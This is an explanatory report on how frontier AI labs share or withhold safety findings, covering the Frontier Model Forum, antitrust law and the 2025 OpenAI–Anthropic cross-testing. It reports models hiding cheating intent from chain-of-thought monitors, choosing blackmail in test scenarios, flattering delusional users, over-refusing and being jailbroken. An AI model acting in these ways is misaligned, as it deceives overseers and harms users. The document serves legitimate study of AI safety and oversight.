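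In 2022 OpenAI reported using human feedback to train language models to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In their judgment, a safety method made up for a more than hundredfold difference in size.

If a lab discovered this method today and kept it secret, its rivals' models would be ruder, less obedient and harder to sell. If the lab shared it, every lab would have a safer product, but also more money to spend on the next, more dangerous one. A private agreement among the labs wouldn't help much, because the worry is what those same labs would do with the method.

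*On closed-door AI safety research* says that training with human feedback made chatbots profitable and so helped fund more capability research, but it treats the method's overall effect as unsettled. Christiano argued in a 2023 review that developers could have got much of the commercial benefit in other ways. If so, secrecy would have delayed the safety benefit without slowing the industry much. A lab deciding whether to publish a method has to guess how soon rivals would find it or a good substitute, and a lab that wants to keep the method for itself can always justify secrecy by guessing that they would take a long time.

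The same dilemma arises with scalable oversight, which means supervising models on tasks that people can't easily check. Labs have published such work despite its commercial value. Delaney and colleagues counted it under human feedback, the largest category of published papers in their survey. A commenter on the post thought labs wouldn't publish it by default because it is so useful for capabilities, and labs may have withheld more of it.

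### Reasons to publish

Publishing helps a lab hire researchers. Many want their names on papers, partly because future employers can't judge work they haven't seen. Delaney and colleagues expect a good reputation for safety to attract both customers and staff.

Another benefit of publishing is that outsiders can find mistakes. Hall and colleagues describe how computer security came to rely on this scrutiny after decades of argument with companies that preferred to hide their designs. Scrutiny only works if outsiders study what a company releases and the company fixes what they find. For frontier AI, they may need access to the model as well as the paper.

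A lab can also gain influence by publishing its safety tests. If a test becomes standard, regulators may adopt it, and rivals would then have to meet requirements that the lab already knows how to meet. Self-interest is another reason to share findings that make rivals safer, because an accident at one lab could bring strict rules for all of them.

A finding shared in confidence doesn't impress recruits, customers or regulators the way a published one can. It may still produce useful criticism and make a rival safer, and the rival may offer something in return. Private exchange therefore removes several reasons to withhold a finding, but also most of the reasons to share it. A lab could therefore fail to get around to showing its competitors a negative result even if it had decided that doing so was safe.

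### What self-driving-car companies do with crash data

Self-driving-car companies have faced a similar choice about their records of crashes and near-crashes. They rarely share these records, although other companies could use them to prevent similar accidents. Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *My Precious Crash Data*, interviewed twelve people who work with the records at these companies. The interviews suggested that companies had too little reason to share, whereas earlier research had concentrated on practical obstacles such as the lack of good sharing tools.

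One barrier to sharing crash records was that the way a company collects, stores and labels its data can show how it trains its driving software. The records are also expensive to prepare, and sharing them could be contentious even between teams in one company. The other barrier was that the interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive asset. One called data "the new gold", because the first company to solve a problem would be the first to reach the market. Another complained that cars all over the San Francisco Bay Area were collecting "the same data over and over".

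Twelve interviews can show what employees believe, but not whether secrecy gives their companies an advantage. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. Crash records come from expensive fleets, while a lab can often describe a failed experiment in a page. A car company must also show that its vehicles are safe before putting them on the road, so safety knowledge is worth more to it than to a lab that can release a chatbot without such proof. If AI regulation came to resemble car regulation, labs might well guard their safety methods more closely.

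Sandhaus and colleagues propose that car companies contribute dangerous road situations to a shared simulator without revealing the software that handles them. An AI lab could similarly describe the circumstances in which an agent misbehaved while keeping its training method and monitoring system private.

### What the companies have done

The most detailed account of a restrictive policy concerns Google DeepMind. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports that seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the *Financial Times* in April 2025 about stricter vetting meant to protect the company's lead. Researchers needed several approvals to publish, and some papers faced a six-month embargo, as *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) also reports. The embargo applied to "strategic" papers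 on generative AI.

Former staff also told the newspaper that DeepMind had withheld results showing Google's models performing worse than others, along with research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* repeats both claims. Withholding the research on OpenAI's models did little harm if DeepMind warned OpenAI privately, but otherwise the company that most needed the finding never got it.

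This account relies largely on unnamed people and concerns AI research in general, so it can't show how much safety research DeepMind withheld. DeepMind also published a plan of more than 100 pages that month for the safety of highly capable AI. But during a six-month embargo, a rival could release a new model without the finding. Nor would the embargo keep the labs' approaches diverse, because it begins after the research is finished.

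Google was also slow to publish test results in 2025. It had promised at a 2024 summit hosted by Britain and South Korea to report its models' capabilities and risks publicly, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without a model card, the document that explains how a developer built and tested a model. A simplified six-page card followed three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

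*On closed-door AI safety research* records a disagreement among former and current OpenAI staff about how much of its safety work the company publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of it was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said OpenAI published most of its work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Both could be right, since French-Owen said most of the safety work he saw concerned practical problems such as abuse, self-harm and bioweapons. But Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to existential risk, and Gao conceded that he might be unusually willing to ignore such pressure. A former policy researcher said getting papers approved had become harder, particularly those that described a problem without a solution.

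Anthropic's staff gave a more favourable account. One told the post's author in late 2023 that the company published safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. Another later said that researchers were "generally very free to publish things" but weighed the value of a paper against the effort. Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that companies like theirs do a large part of all research on testing models for misalignment, and either don't publish it or publish it after long delays. They said this limits the spread of ideas and leaves room for blind spots. At the time, Anthropic was releasing some of its testing materials for other developers to use.

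The statements about OpenAI and Anthropic come from people who chose to speak or whom the post's author happened to know. These statements are good evidence that both companies left safety work unpublished, but not that one withheld more than the other.

More recent evidence covers disclosure in general. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, contains grades from seven outside experts. For information sharing, Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B−, Meta got a D+, and the other five companies got a D or D−. These grades depend on things like whether a company publishes the instructions it gives its models, signs voluntary commitments, reports serious incidents and answers the institute's questionnaire. They don't measure how many negative results a company publishes or how quickly its findings reach rivals, so a company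 can get a good grade and still hoard many safety findings.

The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. This doesn't mean they had become more open about research, since a company can describe its rules for handling danger at length without disclosing which methods failed.

Disclosing weaknesses became riskier in 2026. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its new Claude Fable 5 model within days of release, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. According to a *Wall Street Journal* account summarised by Sherwood News, Amazon researchers had got past some of the model's restrictions, and the order followed conversations between officials and Amazon's head, Andy Jassy. Anthropic called the weakness narrow and said other companies'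 models might share it. A lab that finds a similar flaw in its own model now has to consider that a government might take the product off the market, which could make the lab reluctant to tell even a trusted competitor.

### When rivals publish together

Researchers from competing labs still publish together. In July 2025, more than forty researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can search that text for signs of planned misbehaviour. The researchers warned that the way developers train future models could easily remove this safeguard.

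In an experiment that OpenAI published, researchers penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention and often went on cheating, which made reading its reasoning a less reliable way to detect cheating. A rival needs to know this before it trains its own model in the same way.

The joint paper asked developers to measure how well people can monitor their models' reasoning and to report the results. OpenAI later reported an unflattering result of this kind when it said that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, though it might have done so without the paper's request.

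Rivals can easily publish a joint warning because it reveals few commercial secrets and no single company has to bear the bad press. It may also protect them from each other, since a lab that keeps its model's reasoning readable could otherwise lose ground to one that doesn't. *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with academic colleagues, disclosed more technical detail. It reported that stronger attacks broke most of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and related tricks, a result useful to any lab considering one of those defences. But these papers show only that labs will share some warnings and negative results. A lab would find it much harder to share a method that gives it a better product.

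### What the law makes developers disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. Rivals can read both, but developers may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These reports are confidential. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary, which will be too late and probably too vague to help a rival fix the same problem.

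New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish a framework and to report safety incidents to a state office within 72 hours. Without such deadlines, a developer may disclose an incident late, but the deadlines speed up disclosure only to officials.

In the European Union, makers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Those that follow the EU's code of practice also send the office detailed reports on their models' risks, but publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce those risks.

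None of these laws requires a developer to publish its safety methods or the approaches that didn't work. Judging by the self-driving-car industry, companies probably won't disclose much more than the law demands. Sandhaus and colleagues found that required crash reports often contain little beyond the month, the manufacturer and whether anyone was hurt, and that companies rarely add to them.

### Conversation and changes of job

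Some findings spread without anybody's approval. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes a former member of OpenAI's technical staff as saying that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". Researchers at different labs in the San Francisco area meet at parties and conferences, share houses and change employers. California generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. A researcher who moves can't lawfully take code or confidential documents, but she will still remember that a year of work on some approach led nowhere.

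The economist Eric von Hippel studied this kind of exchange among American steelmakers in *Cooperation between Rivals* (1987). He found that engineers at competing mills regularly gave each other technical advice that their employers regarded as proprietary. An engineer with a problem would call someone he knew at another company and was expected to return the favour. Von Hippel argued that this often benefited the companies too.

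Suppose two labs each have one safety finding. A finding is worth 10 to each lab that has it, plus an extra 4 if the other lab doesn't have it. Each lab then gets 20 if both share and 14 if neither does. If exclusive use added 15 instead of 4, each would get 20 if both shared and 25 if neither did. Sharing is therefore better for both labs whenever a finding's value when shared is greater than the extra value of exclusive use. But each lab would gain even more by taking the other's finding and giving nothing back, so sharing depends on people who expect to need each other's help again.

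By this reasoning, labs should be fairly relaxed about discussing negative results and misleading tests, and should guard a method like training on human feedback much more carefully.

Informal exchange probably does least for the labs that most need help. A lab with few safety researchers has little to offer in return and few people who would understand what they heard. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Developers in China are far from the Californian social circle, and informal news is unlikely to reach them, according to *On closed-door AI safety research*. In conversation, people also tend to pass on the conclusion without the evidence, so a researcher who hears that a rival's monitoring method failed can't tell whether it is worth another try.

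## Private exchange through the Frontier Model Forum and the limits set by competition law

The Frontier Model Forum is meant to be a more dependable channel than informal conversations between researchers, which reach only people who know each other. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the non-profit in July 2023 and asked it to build secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks.

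By June 2026 Amazon and Meta had joined them. The industry funds the Forum, which is classed for tax purposes as a business league, like a chamber of commerce. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a congressional subcommittee that it had a policy against lobbying and had allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations on AI security. Most of what outsiders know about the Forum's record comes from the Forum itself, which has an interest in appearing successful.

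SpaceX, whose AI unit xAI may have no meaningful safety team of its own, doesn't belong to the Forum. Neither do Chinese developers such as DeepSeek or smaller Western ones such as Mistral and Cohere. In February 2026 the Forum announced plans to try sharing with other frontier companies, but it still had the same six members in June.

### The agreement of March 2025

The Forum began with findings that its members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, and when OpenAI reported on people misusing its models, the Forum helped them notify researchers at the other member companies. Meanwhile it spent about a year with the members' lawyers and technical experts working out what else they could exchange. All the members signed the resulting agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three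 categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended functioning. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in a model's training data.
- Threats are attempts to get unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who the attackers may be and how they work.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to build biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

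Suppose an Anthropic researcher finds a jailbreak that probably also works on Google's Gemini. The agreement lets Anthropic send it to Google in confidence but doesn't require it to. Google may then use the jailbreak only for purposes on a fixed list, which the Forum published in the issue brief that accompanied its NIST slides. Google could add the jailbreak to its own tests, strengthen its filters, watch for similar attacks, or generate artificial examples to train Gemini to resist them. It could also use the jailbreak for safety research, incident planning and writing internal safety rules, but not to improve Gemini in ways unrelated to safety.

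The Forum reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, which it published in February 2026, adds that the Forum used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, which are requests that could come from either an honest researcher or an attacker. By May the Forum was claiming that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

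All of this is hard to check because the agreement isn't public. Felstead noted in 2025 that the Forum had released very few details of how sharing works. In later publications, the Forum has described the permitted uses and the general types of material, but not how many findings members have sent, how long each one took to arrive, or whether all six companies contribute. It also hasn't explained whether a member can warn only some of the others, or what happens to a member that receives findings but never shares any. Outsiders therefore can't tell how likely a jailbreak found at one member is to reach another in time.

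The Forum could answer most of these questions without revealing any jailbreaks. Each year it could publish the number of findings sent, the number of members that sent them, the typical delay and the number of fixes that followed. A company might object to a figure that showed it had contributed nothing, but the Forum could leave out company names.

### Findings that fit the categories badly

The three categories suit weaknesses much better than the other kinds of safety finding.

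| Kind of finding | Do the published categories cover it? |
|---|---|
| Test result | Yes, if it shows a dangerous capability. An ordinary rate of misbehaviour probably doesn't count. |
| Training or monitoring method | No category names it, though members report exchanging "safety protocols". |
| Negative result | Only if it exposes a weakness or a dangerous capability. |
| Weakness | Yes. |
| Incident | Yes, if someone attacked a model. It is less clear if a model did harm on its own initiative. |

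Alignment failures, in which a model pursues something its developer didn't intend, are a borderline case under the Forum's agreement. Read broadly, the agreement could cover them as flaws in a model's intended functioning, and its third category mentions autonomy. But the Forum's examples of flaws are jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, data poisoning and other attempts to get past safeguards, all of which involve an attacker. A researcher would know that the agreement let her tell a rival about a jailbreak, but she would probably have to ask a lawyer before reporting that her model had hidden its intentions from a monitor.

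Most negative results don't seem to fit any of the agreement's three categories, so the agreement is least useful for the findings that companies could share with the least harm to their business. Suppose a lab spends three months training a model to admit when it has cheated, and the training makes no difference. Nobody has attacked the model and it has no new dangerous ability, so the result falls outside all three categories.

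The Forum kept the scope narrow on purpose, arguing that a narrow agreement brings together the teams already working on a particular danger and keeps them taking part by giving them information they can act on. Meserole likewise urged Congress to favour useful information over volume. This makes sense for threats, since a security engineer who gets hundreds of alerts a day may miss the important one. The case is weaker for negative results, which nobody has to read on the day they arrive. Members could put rough notes on failed experiments in a shared archive for researchers to search before starting a project.

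The notes could include details of unreleased models that a lab would leave out of a published paper, but only six companies would see the notes.

Dual-use methods raise a different problem, because the agreement relies on recipients using information only for safety. If OpenAI sent Google a training method as useful as human feedback was, Google couldn't use it to make Gemini safer without also making Gemini a better product.

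### The exchange on distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. It becomes adversarial when an outsider violates the teacher company's terms of service by doing it on a large scale, for example by asking Claude millions of questions and training a competing model on the answers.

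In April 2026 Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to help each other detect when Chinese developers copied their models. OpenAI confirmed that it took part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Anthropic had already accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude. An unnamed person said US officials estimated that copying cost Silicon Valley labs billions of dollars in profit a year. The labs had not shown how much of China's progress depended on copying.

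Rivals have good commercial reasons to cooperate here. A cheap imitation of Claude takes customers from ChatGPT as well, so OpenAI wants Anthropic to catch the copier. Sharing a list of suspicious accounts also reveals little about how either company builds its models, and neither gains much by keeping its list secret.

Distillation is also a safety problem. Meserole told Congress that the student model can acquire the teacher model's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier then releases the student model openly, anyone can use those abilities without a company watching for misuse. Information about copying could therefore count as a threat under the 2025 agreement even if nobody lost money.

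Some evidence suggests that the companies care about distillation for reasons beyond safety. When Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share, he said guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable", and he singled out no other subject this way. But the 2025 agreement came first, and its stated purpose was to manage risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Members say they have exchanged jailbreaks under it, although a jailbreak of a rival's model costs them much less than a cheap copy of their own product. Since the Forum publishes no figures, outsiders can't tell which subject gets more attention.

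A shared commercial loss probably makes exchange easier without being necessary for it. Sharing would be more impressive if a member gave its competitors a finding that made their models safer and lost a market lead by doing so. Nothing the Forum has published shows that a member has done this.

Even the exchange on distillation was limited. People familiar with it said the companies weren't sure what they could share under existing antitrust guidance. Their caution may be partly due to the purpose of the exchange. When companies jointly identify a competitor and then each cut off its access, they come closer to conduct that antitrust law forbids than when they warn each other about a jailbreak.

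### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum's May 2026 brief separates information sharing and incident reporting from incident response, the work of containing an incident and recovering from it. If an AI agent in a test tries to open a forbidden internet connection and the system blocks it, nobody is harmed and the law probably requires no report, but other labs would benefit from hearing about it. If the agent gets through and breaks into another company's computers, the developer may have to notify a public authority. Meanwhile, its engineers have to stop the agent, find out what it touched and help the victim, regardless of what the developer reports.

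The Forum wants developers to share near misses like the blocked connection voluntarily, because a law requiring a report of every anomaly would overwhelm officials with trivial reports. According to its slides for NIST, the Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting.

It also wants legal protection for companies that share, warning that they will share less if they fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or the loss of a competitive advantage. It says that taking part in an exchange shouldn't by itself create a duty to report to the government, and that reporting deadlines should leave time for a proper analysis. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on antitrust and on export controls, which can apply when a company gives technical information to a foreigner. He also wanted companies to know when information they volunteered to an agency might become public.

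If the law protects developers who share safety findings with each other, they could use that protection to hide serious incidents from the authorities. Lawmakers can avoid this by making the duty to report depend only on what happened. A company whose AI agent had broken into a hospital's computer systems would have to report it whether or not it had told its rivals.

### Which exchanges competition law treats as suspect

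Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some of these as illegal whatever the companies' reasons, including agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can all bring cases. Private companies and individuals can also sue, and can normally claim three times their losses.

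Exchanging information isn't illegal in itself, but it becomes suspect when it helps competitors coordinate, as it could if they told each other their future prices, product plans or release dates. Felstead thinks sharing incident reports and testing each other's models are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, and that courts would probably uphold most joint safety work under the rule of reason. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis from October 2026, similarly compares sharing model vulnerabilities and defensive techniques with sharing information about cybersecurity threats, which the federal agencies have accepted since 2014. Discussions of model capabilities, training budgets and release timing are riskier.

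Warnings about capabilities of concern, one of the Forum's own categories, are awkward to share because they may reveal what an unreleased model can do, and rivals might guess from this how soon it will go on sale. The sender can reduce the risk by leaving out the model's name and release date and describing only the danger and the test that revealed it. Negative results and jailbreaks seldom raise this problem.

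Agreements to slow down carry much more legal risk than exchanges of findings. Felstead considers several versions of a scheme in which labs pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. A lab that pauses on its own has made no agreement, so Section 1 doesn't apply. Labs that pause because a law requires it are also legally safe. But if labs sign a contract to pause together, a court could treat it as a plain restriction of output. If each lab instead promises a common auditor that it will pause when any lab's model fails, the labs can argue for the rule of reason, but one lab's failure still stops another lab's work.

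Good intentions may not protect AI developers from competition law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this defense in 1978. Companies can't justify suppressing competition by claiming that competition itself is unsafe, and some people now make a similar claim about the race to build more powerful AI.

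### Guidelines and safe harbours

From 2000 onward, companies could consult federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines described "safety zones" in which the antitrust agencies would presume that a joint project was lawful. One zone covered companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%. Another covered joint research when at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes.

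Felstead doubts that these zones would have helped frontier labs. Two labs working together could have met the research zone's condition more easily than a project that included every frontier developer, even though the larger project would do more to protect the public.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without issuing new ones. In 2026 they opened an inquiry into replacing them. By September the Justice Department was also considering guidance specifically on AI safety, according to press reports cited by Mondaq.

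The agencies could promise in new guidelines to judge safety research under the rule of reason, or name exchanges they wouldn't challenge. The guidelines wouldn't stop a private lawsuit, though judges might find them persuasive, and a later administration could withdraw them. Companies can already describe a planned exchange to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says how it would probably respond.

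An older law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, already gives joint research some protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to contractual research ventures, and companies that notify the government of such a venture can limit any damages to actual losses instead of triple that amount. The Act counts exchanging research information as joint research, so it seems to cover a contract to swap negative results. Felstead expects it to cover shared benchmarks and jointly designed tests as well. The Act doesn't protect agreements to restrict output, so it wouldn't cover a pause unless Congress changed it.

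Congress could go further and exempt safety exchanges from competition law altogether. A 2015 law already exempts companies that share information about cyber threats and defences for security purposes. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for sharing information and assistance that help to prevent, investigate or reduce the risks of frontier models. Felstead supports the idea, largely because developers would need to warn each other about some of these risks within hours.

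Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrower bill that, according to Claims Journal, would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. It would therefore cover many alignment failures, which the Forum's categories handle badly, but not ordinary negative results. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In mid-September it still looked unlikely that any AI proposal would pass before 2027.

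### The dispute over an exemption

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow development of the most powerful models. He also asked the government for an antitrust exemption. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes the exemption as a narrow waiver that would let competing developers coordinate on safety without being accused of collusion.

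Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. He compared this to airlines cooperating on safety. He didn't give details of the work, so it is hard to know which kinds of cooperation he thought needed no waiver.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, suspected that the leading developers wanted to protect themselves. According to the Greek technology site Infocom, he argued that their calls for stricter safety measures could preserve their lead by letting them write the rules for everyone else. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, made a similar complaint: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging."

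Antitrust officials from both parties doubted that safety work needed an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said existing law allowed for such work and offered to meet with any frontier lab that had a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said the antitrust laws didn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, pointed out that AI companies had no exemption from existing laws.

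In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption, but many thought agency guidance or prompt business review letters would help. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition.

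Amodei and Lehane disagreed less than it seems if they had different kinds of coordination in mind. Lehane's view is persuasive for exchanges of jailbreaks, incident lessons and failed experiments, which enforcers have shown little interest in punishing. Amodei had more reason to worry because he wanted the industry to slow down, and a company that signed an agreement to do so would take a large legal risk. The requests also seem to have grown. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

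Companies that seek antitrust protection for both sharing safety findings and agreeing to slowdowns may make the first, which is easier to get, harder to obtain. A lawmaker who opposes letting OpenAI and Google agree to delay their models may well vote against a bill that would also let them warn each other about a biological threat. Congress or the agencies could deal with the exchange of findings first and consider slowdowns separately.

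Gomez's objection is strongest against slowdowns and standards, since the leading companies could design either to suit themselves. It is much weaker against publishing a finding, because Cohere can read it too. The Forum is an intermediate case, since its six members can see each other's jailbreaks while Cohere has to find the same flaws itself. The Forum has a security reason to limit membership, because every additional recipient could leak. But it could admit any developer that met a published security standard, which would answer part of the objection and get warnings to more of the companies that need them. Mondaq advises companies that plan to collaborate on safety to consider whether they will harm those they exclude, so antitrust law may be a reason to share more widely.

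Cohere has agreed to some common standards. In November 2026 it joined OpenAI, Anthropic and seven other companies in signing the "Paris call for AI safety and security", according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. They promised to provide early warnings, allow some independent testing and follow common technical standards. Google and Meta didn't sign, and nobody has yet explained how the signatories would enforce these promises.

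### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also want to set up their own standards body. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-wide one in July 2026, with backing from the US government. The three companies were discussing the idea before Amodei's essay appeared, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI publicly confirmed on 15 September that they were working on it, according to The Straits Times's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

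Later that month The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing people familiar with the plan, that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had provisionally named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to run it. By early December neither the companies nor any major news outlet appeared to have announced a launch.

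The companies' model for the AI body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them and answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. By contrast, the AI body would apparently have no government agency overseeing it, and a developer could refuse to join. Meta might well refuse, since Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products.

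A standards body would be easier to defend legally than an agreement to slow down, because the law on joint research also requires courts to judge organisations under the rule of reason while they develop standards. But standards that set conditions for releasing a model could restrict output in much the same way as a pause.

ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the body is expected to turn the companies' public safety commitments into practical benchmarks and help developers test advanced models before release. The founders were also considering whether the body should test models itself. Common tests would make figures like OpenAI's for Astra comparable with those of other labs. Testers who worked with several labs might also notice that two labs had tried the same failed safeguard. But they could tell a third lab only if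 the founders let them, and none of the reported plans mentions passing findings from one developer to another.

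## Testing a rival's models: the 2025 OpenAI–Anthropic exercise and later cross-lab evaluations

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models well before they began planning a standards body. In June and early July 2025, each ran its own safety tests on models the other was already selling, and on 27 August they published parallel reports. A lab that tests a rival's models may find failures the developer missed. It may also find that its tests, which it has mostly used on its own models, work badly on other developers' models.

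### How the exercise worked

Anthropic tested two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models through their APIs, the interfaces that outside programmers use to send requests to a model. The models were therefore tested without the further instructions and filters that ChatGPT and the Claude app can add. Each company also relaxed some of the external safety filters on its API because they would have blocked parts of the tests. The results show how the models tended to behave under pressure, which is often worse than what an ordinary customer would have seen.

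Neither company could examine the other's models as closely as its own. Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic couldn't use any test that depends on a model's private reasoning text, and they left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because their tools didn't work with it. OpenAI could see more of Claude's reasoning and quoted passages from it in its own report. The companies showed each other their results before publication to reduce the chance of serious misunderstandings.

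### Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models

Anthropic did most of its testing with an automated auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals. The researchers gave it 250 seed prompts, each describing a situation to explore. The auditor played the user, invented documents and tools for the model being tested to work with, and changed its approach as the conversation developed. Another copy of Opus 4 scored the conversations, usually without being told which model was being tested. The scores were averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. The researchers also read some of the transcripts.

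Bowman and colleagues reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with harmful requests more readily than the researchers had expected, including some involving drugs, weapons and terrorism. Claude Opus 4 did some of the same things but resisted more. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 were the most cautious. In a less extreme case, a simulated financial firm asked GPT-4.1 to advise a 68-year-old retired widow who was worried about volatility. The model recommended a risky portfolio that would have roughly tripled the firm's fees.

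o3 was occasionally too cautious, clearly refusing something it should have done in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. These conversations were extreme cases, so the rates in ordinary use were probably lower.

Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too easily. In the worst cases, a model encouraged a simulated user who seemed delusional. It usually began by suggesting that the user seek help, then became more supportive after the user ignored this. This was especially common in GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's own Opus 4. Even o3 went along with a simulated cancer patient's increasingly elaborate story about being poisoned by an oncologist.

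Anthropic also used hand-built scenarios in which a model acting as an office agent could blackmail someone. It had to modify the scenarios to test o3 and o4-mini. In the modified versions, o3 chose blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. Because of the modifications, these figures are a poor basis for comparing the two models with the others. Bowman and colleagues treat the scenarios as proof that models will sometimes behave this way, not as a measure of how often they do. Anthropic also tested whether models could carry out a harmful task without a monitor noticing, and none succeeded often enough to cause it acute concern.

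A second automated auditor from the same company gave slightly different results. It chose its own lines of attack and investigated each model 50 times, for about half an hour each time. OpenAI's models again seemed somewhat easier to misuse than Anthropic's, but this time o3 was no better than the Claude models.

### OpenAI's tests of Claude

OpenAI first tested how the models handled conflicting instructions. A business that builds a product on a model gives it instructions in a system message, such as to keep a password secret, and a user may then try to get the model to break them. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores on the easier of two secret-keeping tests, and Claude did as well as OpenAI's best models or slightly better on the harder one. Claude also did best in longer conversations in which the user pushed against the system message, but it had an advantage because OpenAI's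 testers had developed those conversations by attacking OpenAI's models.

Claude did less well at resisting misuse. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways. An automatic grader scored o3 and o4-mini above both Claude models. OpenAI's researchers read a large sample of the apparent failures and concluded that grading mistakes caused most of the gap. In a gentler test, the model had to act as a maths tutor and avoid giving away the answer. Sonnet 4 with reasoning off did much better than Opus 4 with reasoning on, although OpenAI had generally found that reasoning made models safer.

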